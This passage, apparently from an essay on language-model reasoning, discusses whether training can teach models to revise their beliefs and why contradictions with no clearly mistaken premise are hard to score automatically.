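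The evidence suggests that training can teach a model to revise its beliefs, at least when the new information is explicit and has one correct interpretation. Nothing in the transformer's design seems to rule this out. The studies mostly cover small models and models released before mid-2026, so they provide little evidence of how often the strongest current models fail.

Training would be harder on contradictions where nothing shows which premise is mistaken. A program can score an answer about a corrected circuit reading because only one set of faults fits. If a prompt includes the premises that Green studied at the school, that its graduates are architects and that he is not an architect, a program can penalize a model for affirming all three. But it has no basis for rewarding one way of resolving the contradiction over another until someone specifies which premise to trust more.
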